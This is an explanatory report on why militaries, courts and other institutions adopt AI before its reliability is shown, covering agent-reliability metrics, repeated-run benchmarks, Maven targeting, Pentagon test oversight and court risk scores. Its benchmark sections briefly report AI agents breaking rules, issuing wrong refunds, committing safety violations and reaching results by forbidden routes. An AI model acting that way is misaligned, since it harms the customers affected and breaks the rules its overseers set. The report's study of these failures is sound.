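# Why institutions adopt AI before it is shown to be reliable: militaries, courts, hospitals and finance

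## What does it mean for adoption to run ahead of reliability?

Militaries, courts, hospitals and financial firms use artificial intelligence (AI) in work where people can lose their lives, liberty or savings because of an error. An institution sometimes starts to rely on a system before tests have shown that it is reliable enough for the job, and sometimes avoids a system that tests well. Telling these cases apart requires measuring both use and reliability, but the most commonly quoted figures are poor measures of both.

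### Adoption, diffusion and intensity of use

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which treats AI as a "normal technology" like electricity, divides the path from research to everyday use into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption spreads. The essay argues that these stages move at different speeds, so a leap in methods is weak evidence of change in offices and hospital wards. It also predicts that diffusion will be slow wherever safety is at stake.

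An institution adopts a system when it decides to use it in its real work. A hospital, for example, has adopted a system once its staff work with it, not when it gets a licence or its software supplier switches on a new feature.

Even an accurate adoption figure doesn't show how much people use a technology. The essay cites a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so this use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The same survey found faster uptake than for the personal computer, which had reached 20% of adults three years after its mass-market launch. But a computer was expensive, and trying a chatbot costs almost nothing. AI may well have spread more slowly when measured by hours of use. These numbers are two years old and surely too low now, but a newer count of users would still leave out how much they use it.

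A survey of how many firms use AI counts a bank whose marketing staff polish emails with a chatbot the same as a bank that lets a model reject loan applications without human review. The share of firms using AI could double without putting any customer at greater risk, or stay flat while existing users move from note-taking to decisions. A measure of intensity of use therefore has to cover how consequential the task is as well as how often the system does it.

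### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average. Developers usually report it as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of marking them. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will perform its intended function without failure, for a given period, under given conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain why nobody can yet compute this probability for an AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools such as a browser or a booking system. It is unclear what counts as failure, since an agent may reach the right result by a forbidden route. Nobody can list the web pages and requests the agent will meet, and its surroundings keep changing.

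The Princeton University team measured behaviour that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries already care about, using twelve metrics grouped into four dimensions. Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task end the same way, with similar steps and at similar cost. Robustness is whether the agent stays accurate when a tool crashes, a database changes its date format, or a user words the request differently. Safety here means only how often the agent breaks rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and how much harm the violations do.

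The remaining dimension, predictability, is how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it is right. It has two parts, and an agent can have one without the other. Calibration means that the agent gets about 80% of tasks right when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination means that it reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

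The metric for outcome consistency shows how much reliability can differ from accuracy. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, the task scores (2p − 1)². This equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), to its maximum of 0.25, which occurs when p is one half. A task that the agent solves in 80% of runs scores 0.36, while a task that it never solves scores a perfect 1, because the metric is designed to measure consistency regardless of accuracy.

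Two agents with 60% accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. An agent that always solves the same six tasks out of ten scores 1 for consistency, while one that solves each task in 60% of its runs scores 0.04. An institution can avoid giving the first agent the four tasks it fails, but it has no safe set of tasks to give the second.

Requiring an agent to succeed repeatedly can lower its success rate further. If an agent solves a task 90% of the time and the runs are independent, it will solve that task five times in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If 90% is instead an average over many tasks, the five-in-a-row rate could be anywhere from 59% to 90%. It would be 90% if the agent always solved the same nine tasks in ten and never solved the tenth. Only repeated runs can narrow the range.

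### What two years of new models changed

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ending with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require web browsing and work with files. They also used tau-bench, in which the agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings or issue refunds, but kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded each instruction in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, changed the format of the data and asked the agents how confident they were. They then used another language model to check the transcripts for broken rules.

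Accuracy rose steadily on both tau-bench and GAIA over the 24 months. Overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, and small models often matched or beat large ones on consistency. Many agents that coped well with a crashed tool still had trouble with paraphrased instructions.

Newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, did have much better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they succeeded. The latest models also broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it will complete from those it will fail, improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

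The headline finding, that reliability has barely improved, partly reflects how the team built its index. The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster, so one of the clearest improvements, in safety, does not count. Two ninths of the score measure how well models cope with tool failures and format changes, where most were already near the maximum and had little room to improve. Another two ninths measure whether the agent takes the same steps at the same cost each time, which matters much less to someone who only needs the right answer than to an auditor. The finding is fair for outcome consistency but too pessimistic for calibration and rule-following.

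The team lists further limits. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of real work. Each ran with a single scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools), and a different one might have produced a different profile. The model that judged safety can make mistakes. The team also set temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero where the models allowed it, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than in these tests.

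A more basic objection is that greater capability will make the subject redundant, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at perfect accuracy, but answer that no current model is near it on realistic tasks. How far the objection holds below perfect accuracy is an empirical question, and newer models offer some evidence.

### Models from the second half of 2026

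The models in such a study are no longer the latest by the time it appears, which gives rise to the argument that tests go out of date too fast to wait for. Later benchmarks have kept the simplest part of the method, which is to run each task several times and count how many tasks the agent solves every time. Their results suggest that consistency varies a good deal between strong models and drops on harder tasks.

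Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of repeated runs in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They gave models 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If it had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have solved only about three tasks in ten thousand all 20 times. Its failures are instead concentrated in the remaining tasks, which is easier to manage than failures spread evenly across all of them.

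This is not true of every strong model. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, scored 57.4% on single runs, nine points behind Opus 5. But it solved only 17.6% of the tasks every time, 30 points behind. A buyer who compared only the usual single-run scores would have missed most of that gap. The small Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks in at least one of 20 tries, but only 10.9% in all 20.

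Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *APIFlow-Bench*, which tested models from the middle of that year on tasks that involve calling other software. Requiring success in all five runs instead of one lowered the leading models' scores by 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points, and the small GPT-5.4 mini's by 26.3. The objection that capability brings reliability therefore looks fairly good for clearly specified work of this kind.

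Reliability looks worse on harder work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 programming tasks in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied statistically on average score. In five runs per task, Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and every time on 9, while Astra earned them at least once on 36 and every time on 15. Opus 5.5 is therefore the better choice for somebody who can run a model several times and check the results, and Astra is better for somebody who gets one attempt. The organisers chose the tasks because they were difficult for current models, so every model looks less dependable than it would on routine work.

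Task difficulty seems to explain much of the difference between these results. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), the gap between the share of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol solved sometimes and the share it solved always was 9 points for simple tasks and 27 points for compound ones. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 96.5% of its engineering simulation tasks at least once in three tries and 77.1% on all three. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on building video games, the success rate was about 31 points lower when all five attempts had to succeed than when only one did. The models still ranked in nearly the same order on single-attempt and all-five results (a rank correlation of 0.90). More capable models therefore tend to be more reliable, but capability is a poor guide to how reliable a model will be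 on a particular job.

Repeated attempts also reveal failures to follow rules. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tested four models on 110 requests that looked harmless but could lead to harm. Every model except GPT-6 Astra committed a safety violation in at least one of five attempts on most of the tasks.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A test can be repeatable but have low construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures what people take it to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, and tests little of lawyers' daily work. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes an employer whose model accurately predicts how long staff stay. If the employer reads a low score as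 a lack of diligence and rejects the applicant, the model's accuracy does not justify the decision, because length of stay also depends on working conditions and other job offers.

Mukundan and colleagues separate two further demands, internal and external validity. A study has internal validity if it supports its conclusion for the setting it examined, which it may not do if the model got its score through a leak or a shortcut in the data. It has external validity if the conclusion also holds for the people, place and workflow in which an institution will use the system. These demands give a rough ranking of the evidence an institution might have before it adopts a system.

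A vendor's claim comes last. It may rest on careful work, but the seller chose the tasks and the buyer usually cannot check them.

Public benchmarks are better because outsiders can rerun them, but reruns often give unstable results. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that results varied between runs on 18% of them for the steadiest model and 46% for the least steady. Tasks recorded as successes tended to score lower when rerun, and recorded failures tended to score higher, so the average hardly moved and hid the instability. The tasks can also be faulty. Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study that found flawed tasks in 7 of 10 popular agent benchmarks. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Many benchmarks also use a language model to play the customer, and changing that model shifted success rates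 by up to 9 points.

Local validation, in which the institution tests the system on its own data and cases, addresses much of the question of external validity. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The evidence that it can detect the disease is strong, because doctors can define the disease and see it in the photographs. Whether the software should guide referrals at a given clinic depends on that clinic's patients, image quality and staff, so someone has to test it there.

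A field trial goes further by comparing outcomes when real staff use the system with outcomes when they work without it. Done properly, it tests the whole process end to end, including the people. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, such a test is the only sure way to learn whether an application is useful. But it is slow and expensive, and it covers one version of a product that may soon change.

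Monitoring after deployment is hard to place in the ranking. It covers real use at full scale and may be the only way to see rare disasters or gradual decline, but it comes after the decision to adopt and is easy to misread. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of self-driving cars. US regulators collect crash reports, but a company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash, so a raw count is weak evidence of which cars are safer. Severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles.

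The people who rate a system can also distort the record of its performance. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied 2,611 job interviews that an AI agent had conducted. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the 0.53 by which the agent improved between March and August 2026. A change of reviewers had hidden most of that improvement in the raw scores. Monitoring therefore can't replace a field trial when an institution is deciding whether to adopt a system, although it is the only adequate basis for deciding whether to keep using one.

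### The reliability gap

Adoption runs ahead of reliability when an institution starts using a system before tests have shown that it is as reliable as the use requires. The reliability gap is how far the system's measured reliability falls short of that requirement when use begins.

How reliable an AI system must be for a given use depends on how much harm an error would do, how well the people or older tools it replaces did the job, and whether anyone checks its output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably the rest of the time may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when it works alone. The US aviation regulator has set a numerical threshold of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Where an institution has set no such threshold, reasonable people can disagree about whether the same test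 results show that adoption has run ahead of reliability.

A system's measured reliability may also be higher or lower than its true reliability. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs of the same task, differences between tasks, and uncertainty due to the finite size of any test. This last uncertainty is larger than most people would expect. If a hospital tries a system on 100 independent cases and sees no failures, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 cases without a failure.

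A wide gap therefore means that evidence of reliability is lacking, not that the system is bad. An institution that adopts an untested system may find that it works very well. But the institution still gambled, often with other people's lives or money, and a good result does not show that it had grounds for confidence at the start. Institutions can also make the reverse mistake of not using a system that has met the required standard in their own setting. The people who would have benefited then lose out, and their loss will not appear in any incident report.

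## Has military use of AI outrun its testing?

On the public evidence, military use of AI has outrun its testing. The US military now uses AI to help find and strike thousands of targets, but the latest public accuracy figures for its main targeting system date from early 2024, when the software did worse than soldiers. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) may have better results that it keeps secret, so outsiders cannot conclude that the system is unreliable. But while the use of AI grew, the offices that should check such systems lost staff or never hired them.

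### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because it was collecting far more video than it could watch. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that one analyst would have needed 85 years to go through the images that one company's satellites, Maxar's, collected in a single day in 2022.

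Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it. Maven is now a programme of several AI projects, including automated target recognition, and people view and act on the results through a software platform called the Maven Smart System. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract rose above $1 billion in May 2025. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg announced that the platform would become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion in its 2027 budget for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

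### What the models do and what the operator approves

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in its version of Maven in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen a lot. Maven can combine drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written documents on one map.

Computer-vision models search live video and satellite images for objects such as vehicles, and Maven draws a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts can confirm or correct the label. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, an operator selects a detection and sees which aircraft or other weapons are nearby. An algorithm can rank them. The operator compares their time to strike, distance and fuel, chooses one, orders the strike and watches the effect, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this used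 to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

The large language models answer analysts' questions in ordinary English, search documents and look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that handles the government's satellite imagery, says they also help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible courses of action.

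It is easier to test whether a model can identify objects than whether it can interpret a commander's intentions. Someone can go back to a photograph and check whether the object in the yellow box was a tank. There may never be a way to establish whether a model's account of a commander's intentions was correct, so a test would need experts to agree on what a good answer looks like.

Maven is decision support, not an autonomous weapon, because a person formally approves both the label and the strike. Some experts doubt that this approval is much of a safeguard. The Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Mysyshyn argued that the person often lacks the time, information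 or standing to challenge the software's recommendations.

### How much the military uses AI

All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in each region, now use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir, which sells it, claims that the number has doubled every six months for over two years, and CSIS extrapolates from that rate to estimate roughly 80,000 users about a year later. Some of the new users will not use Maven for targeting, because the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, supply chains and budgets.

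In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. According to CSIS, that is ten times what was possible before the system existed.

GenAI.mil is a separate portal through which Pentagon staff can use general-purpose AI tools from Google, OpenAI and xAI. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. A month earlier, the Pentagon had announced a 1,775% rise in AI use, to nearly nineteen times the starting level. But Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, noted that adoption was still under 50%, so the steep rise mostly reflects a low starting point. GenAI.mil has perhaps twenty times as many users as Maven, but an error in a target list can kill people, whereas one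 in a draft memo is usually harmless.

### The accuracy figures from 2024

The public figures on Maven's accuracy come from Katrina Manson's Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (February 2024). It reported that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects such as tanks about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy could fall below 30%.

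These figures are old, but they bear on when the military began to rely on the system. In the same month, Bloomberg reported that Maven's vision models had helped find targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The military was therefore already using the software in combat when it scored 24 points below soldiers.

One reasonable defence of this is that if nobody would otherwise have watched the footage, a detector that finds 60% of the tanks is better than nothing, provided that people check what it finds. How much better depends on the rate of false alarms, which Bloomberg's figures leave out. Suppose an area holds 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks, and the software finds 60 of the tanks. If it also mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for tanks, it will raise 99 false alarms, and only 38% of the boxes on the screen will contain a tank. If it mistakes 0.1% of them,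 86% of the boxes will contain a tank. A commander can't tell which of these systems the unit has from a single percentage for "correct identification".

CSIS writes that "by all accounts" Maven performs dramatically better than it did in 2024, and image recognition in general has improved a lot since then. In November 2026, Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" (Mitchell 2026, *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*). None of these claims comes with a published test. The software very likely scores above 60% now, but the public cannot know whether it scores 80% or 99%, or how well it works in snow, in smoke or against an enemy who is trying to hide.

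The Army trusts AI more for some tasks than for others. Damchik also said that suppliers have continually overpromised on automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn't exist today". Damchik thinks AI can speed up searches, but that analysis is partly an art and still needs a human mind. This seems to conflict with Batir's description of language models that help to interpret enemy intent. The two may only disagree about where helping ends and analysis begins, but no public test shows at what point the models become unreliable.

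### The case that speed and accuracy improved together

Defenders of Maven deny that the military traded accuracy for speed. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Software that gathers the data leaves them more time to think. A single map also removes the errors people make when copying coordinates from one system to another, and it can show where civilians and friendly forces are. Stanley said that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with possible targets already marked.

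These mechanisms are all plausible, and together they make a good case that Maven could improve accuracy, but the evidence that it did is weaker. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people using Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people and was widely seen as the most efficient in US history. The quoted passage includes no error rate, and the comparison suggests that some of the time saved may have come from human review, since each person was responsible for about a hundred times as much of the work. An anonymous official's estimate that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, also concerns only speed.

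Volume matters as well as accuracy. If the military strikes ten times as many targets a day, the share of mistaken strikes has to fall by nine tenths just to keep the daily number of mistakes the same. A doubling of accuracy per target, which would be a great technical success, would still leave five times as many mistakes. ("Doubling" here means halving the error rate.)

Oliverio reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned at the September hearing that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different outputs. He also warned that it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards why a system made a recommendation. Good results in one theatre are therefore weak evidence that a system will work in another, where the terrain, weather and enemy equipment differ.

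Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made a more direct argument, which does not depend on accuracy having improved. In a January 2026 speech, he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Stanley has also called the old way of doing things the riskiest course of action. If a slower force would lose more soldiers or a war, it may be right to use a system before testing has finished. This amounts to setting the required level of reliability lower than critics do. That could be right, but judging it requires knowing how often the system errs.

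### Tests of language models for military work

Public testing of language models for military purposes is scarce, and little of it concerns targeting. In January 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the results of a pilot in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot, and reported over 800 possible weaknesses or biases. Such an exercise is good at finding ways a model can fail, but because participants are looking for failures, it does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

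Academic researchers have come closer to measuring reliability. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models the same simulated crisis repeatedly and compared the plans they wrote. All five gave inconsistent answers. Those models are long out of date. Rabanser and colleagues still found low consistency between runs in much later models, though newer models may well be steadier than the original five. A staff officer who asks a model for a course of action gets one answer and normally doesn't know whether asking again would have produced the opposite.

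### Israel and Ukraine

Israel's Lavender system is unusual because its users reportedly measured its accuracy before they relied on it. Yuval Abraham described it in *"Lavender"* (2024), for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak marked about 37,000 as suspected militants. Before the army approved its wide use, staff checked a sample of several hundred people and judged the system to be right about 90% of the time.

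If the 90% accuracy rate held for everyone on the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The dispute in this case is therefore more about how good a test result must be before an army acts on it than about the absence of a test. The 90% figure is also uncertain, because it is not known how the checkers decided who was a militant, or whether the rate stayed the same when the army changed the score above which a person counted as a militant. The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

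In Ukraine, AI often does a narrower job, steering a drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has chosen, where Russian jamming would otherwise cut the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. This is a field estimate with no published method, and it doesn't measure whether the pilot chose the right target. Soldiers at the front find out quickly when a drone misses, but analysts who build a target list from hundreds of miles away may never learn that an entry was wrong.

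### The office that checks the tests

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after a series of embarrassing weapons failures, some of them in combat. The armed services generally run their own tests, but DOT&E approves the plans, judges whether the tests were realistic enough and reports the results to Congress and the defence secretary. This makes it the main independent check on claims that a weapon works.

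In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, as Military Times reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He expected the change to save $300 million a year and reduce bureaucracy. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). GAO accepted that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

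The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, has its weakest coverage among the programmes that move fastest. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a route for fielding new equipment quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in 2024 to watch this route more closely, yet by February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such projects. According to Military Times, the staff who assess individual programmes warned that the services could use fast routes to avoid tests that the law requires. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the campaigning watchdog the Project On Government Oversight, reports that the office's oversight list shrank by 99 programmes. That number probably overstates the loss somewhat, because DOT&E merged some entries and kept others under one of its two kinds of oversight.

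DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year to September 2025, treats AI mainly as something the Pentagon is not yet equipped to test. Measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems will take experts in software integration and data analysis, and after the staff cuts DOT&E plans to study which skills the testing workforce lacks. The office also wants simulated ranges for testing autonomous systems and better surveys of operators' workload and frustration. It considers these surveys more important than ever now that the military plans to use AI so widely. It did complete a report for the Senate on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

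The annual report has no programme chapter on Maven. DOT&E oversees programmes that are very expensive, are of strong interest to Congress or the Pentagon, or provide a critical combat capability, and Maven appears to meet all three criteria. The services may still have tested Maven, and some test results are classified, but the public report where people would normally look for an independent verdict doesn't contain one.

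The annual report also shows why independent testing is worth having. DOT&E could judge the combat effectiveness of only 11 systems that year, few if any of them mainly AI, and rated four as effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With so few systems, a result this poor would occur by chance about one year in five, so it is not good evidence of a decline. Even in normal years, nearly half of the systems that reach this stage fall short in some way. In ten of its 28 evaluation reports, the office could not reach at least one of its usual verdicts because early testing produced too little data.

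### What GAO found in ten AI projects

In October 2026 GAO published a second review, *Artificial Intelligence*, about the Pentagon's rules for using AI responsibly. The Pentagon had told GAO of 378 AI uses as of February 2026, though officials thought the true number was probably higher. GAO chose ten parts of the department and asked each about one project. The projects included recognizing targets, processing surveillance data and helping with tactical decisions.

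The standard was a 2021 Pentagon memo with six principles, which call for verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Four of the ten officials said that none of their project's requirements matched these principles. Seven expected someone to continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use, and three did not know whether anyone would. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that every office had taken at least one step towards proper governance, and that nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

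Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. This may be a good sign, though news coverage treated it as a bad one. Every system of this kind has risks, and these six teams had looked for them. The four teams that had identified none are more concerning, unless it was too early in their projects to identify any.

These findings are about procedure, so a project could satisfy all six principles and still misidentify tanks. GAO also warned that ten projects can't represent the whole department. It conducted its survey between June and August 2025, before the Iran war and before Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force in his January 2026 strategy, so current practice may be better or worse. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some of the projects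 were at an early stage and that the principles were never binding rules.

GAO found that the Pentagon division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in a 2022 plan were unfinished. The council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by late October. In November it changed the name of the division's parent office, which also supports Maven, to the Super Intelligence Office (Soldier Systems, 2026).

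### The Minab school strike

During the Iran war, an American strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press accounts trace the error to an outdated entry in a target database. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that US officials have blamed old intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings by 26 November.

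The companies involved have not accepted that their products caused the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

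These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Palantir could be right about its software if Maven displayed the old entry as designed, and officers may still have trusted the entry because it appeared on a polished screen alongside hundreds of good ones. It is also possible that AI played no part and the same mistake would have happened with paper files. American forces made fatal errors with old target data long before Maven existed, as when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Only the Pentagon's records can show what happened, and until it publishes them the strike should not count as a proven failure of AI.

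The strike shows that the usual accuracy score measures too little. A vision model can identify a building correctly but cannot detect that the database is wrong about what the building is for. Testers could look for this weakness by planting outdated entries in an exercise and counting how many the people and software catch before the simulated strike. The published results from Scarlet Dragon report how few people the work required but include no test of this kind.

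### Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons

Anthropic's Claude was the first model from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it supplied Maven's language features. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted a new contract that allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance inside the United States and on fully autonomous lethal weapons.

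Anthropic explicitly objected to the weapons on grounds of reliability. In a public statement in February 2026, Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but wrote that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability. It did not object to Claude's use as decision support, where a person approves each strike and the model can, in principle, be less reliable.

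Amodei published no weapons test to support this view. Still, a company seldom tells a customer that its product isn't good enough, and Anthropic suffered for doing so. The Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", which obliges military suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic has challenged the label in court, with mixed results so far, according to CSIS. The Pentagon's position was mainly about who decides how the military uses AI. Its January 2026 strategy, as GAO summarises it, calls for models without usage policies that could limit lawful military work. Anthropic could be right about the technology even if elected governments, not companies, should make such decisions.

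The dispute also created a new testing problem. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, and one or more of their models may replace Claude in Maven. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's AI work, said that the department would never again depend on a single model. Using several models protects it against losing a supplier, but whatever the military has learned about Claude's errors in two years of use won't transfer to a replacement, even one with similar benchmark scores. Palantir describes its platform as model-agnostic, which means that a new model will run on it, but the Pentagon would still have to measure how often that model is wrong.

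## Has the use of AI in courts outrun its testing?

Lawyers and judges began to use generative AI before independent tests had shown it was reliable enough for legal work, and courts now find invented or misused law in filings every week. Many American judges also see risk scores before they release or sentence a defendant. These scores are older and simpler than generative AI, and researchers have tested them much more thoroughly, though often only after courts had adopted them. In Kentucky, at least, the accuracy of the scores mattered less than how judges used them.

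### Risk scores for defendants

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to guess whether that person will return to court and stay out of trouble. Judges used to make this guess from experience, without standard guidelines (University of Michigan, 2023), but risk-assessment instruments now give them a numerical score.

Some instruments are simple enough to score by hand. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), used in Kentucky and many other places, relies on nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record. To estimate the risk of missing court, it adds one point if another charge was pending at the time of the arrest, one if the defendant has any past conviction, and one if the defendant missed a hearing more than two years ago. One missed hearing in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. The total, from 0 to 7, is converted to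 a scale of 1 to 6. A defendant with one past conviction and one recent missed hearing has three points, which converts to a 4. The developers chose the facts and the points by looking at who had missed court in past cases, so the score describes how often similar people missed court.

A points table gives the same defendant the same score every time, so the doubt is about its accuracy.

The best-known test of accuracy, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), examined COMPAS, a commercial tool with a questionnaire of up to 137 items. Dressel and Farid took 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked people recruited online, with no legal training, to read a few facts about each and predict whether he or she would reoffend within two years. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. The untrained people were right 62% of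 the time on average, and 67% when a group decided by majority vote. A formula that used only age and number of past convictions was also right about 67% of the time.

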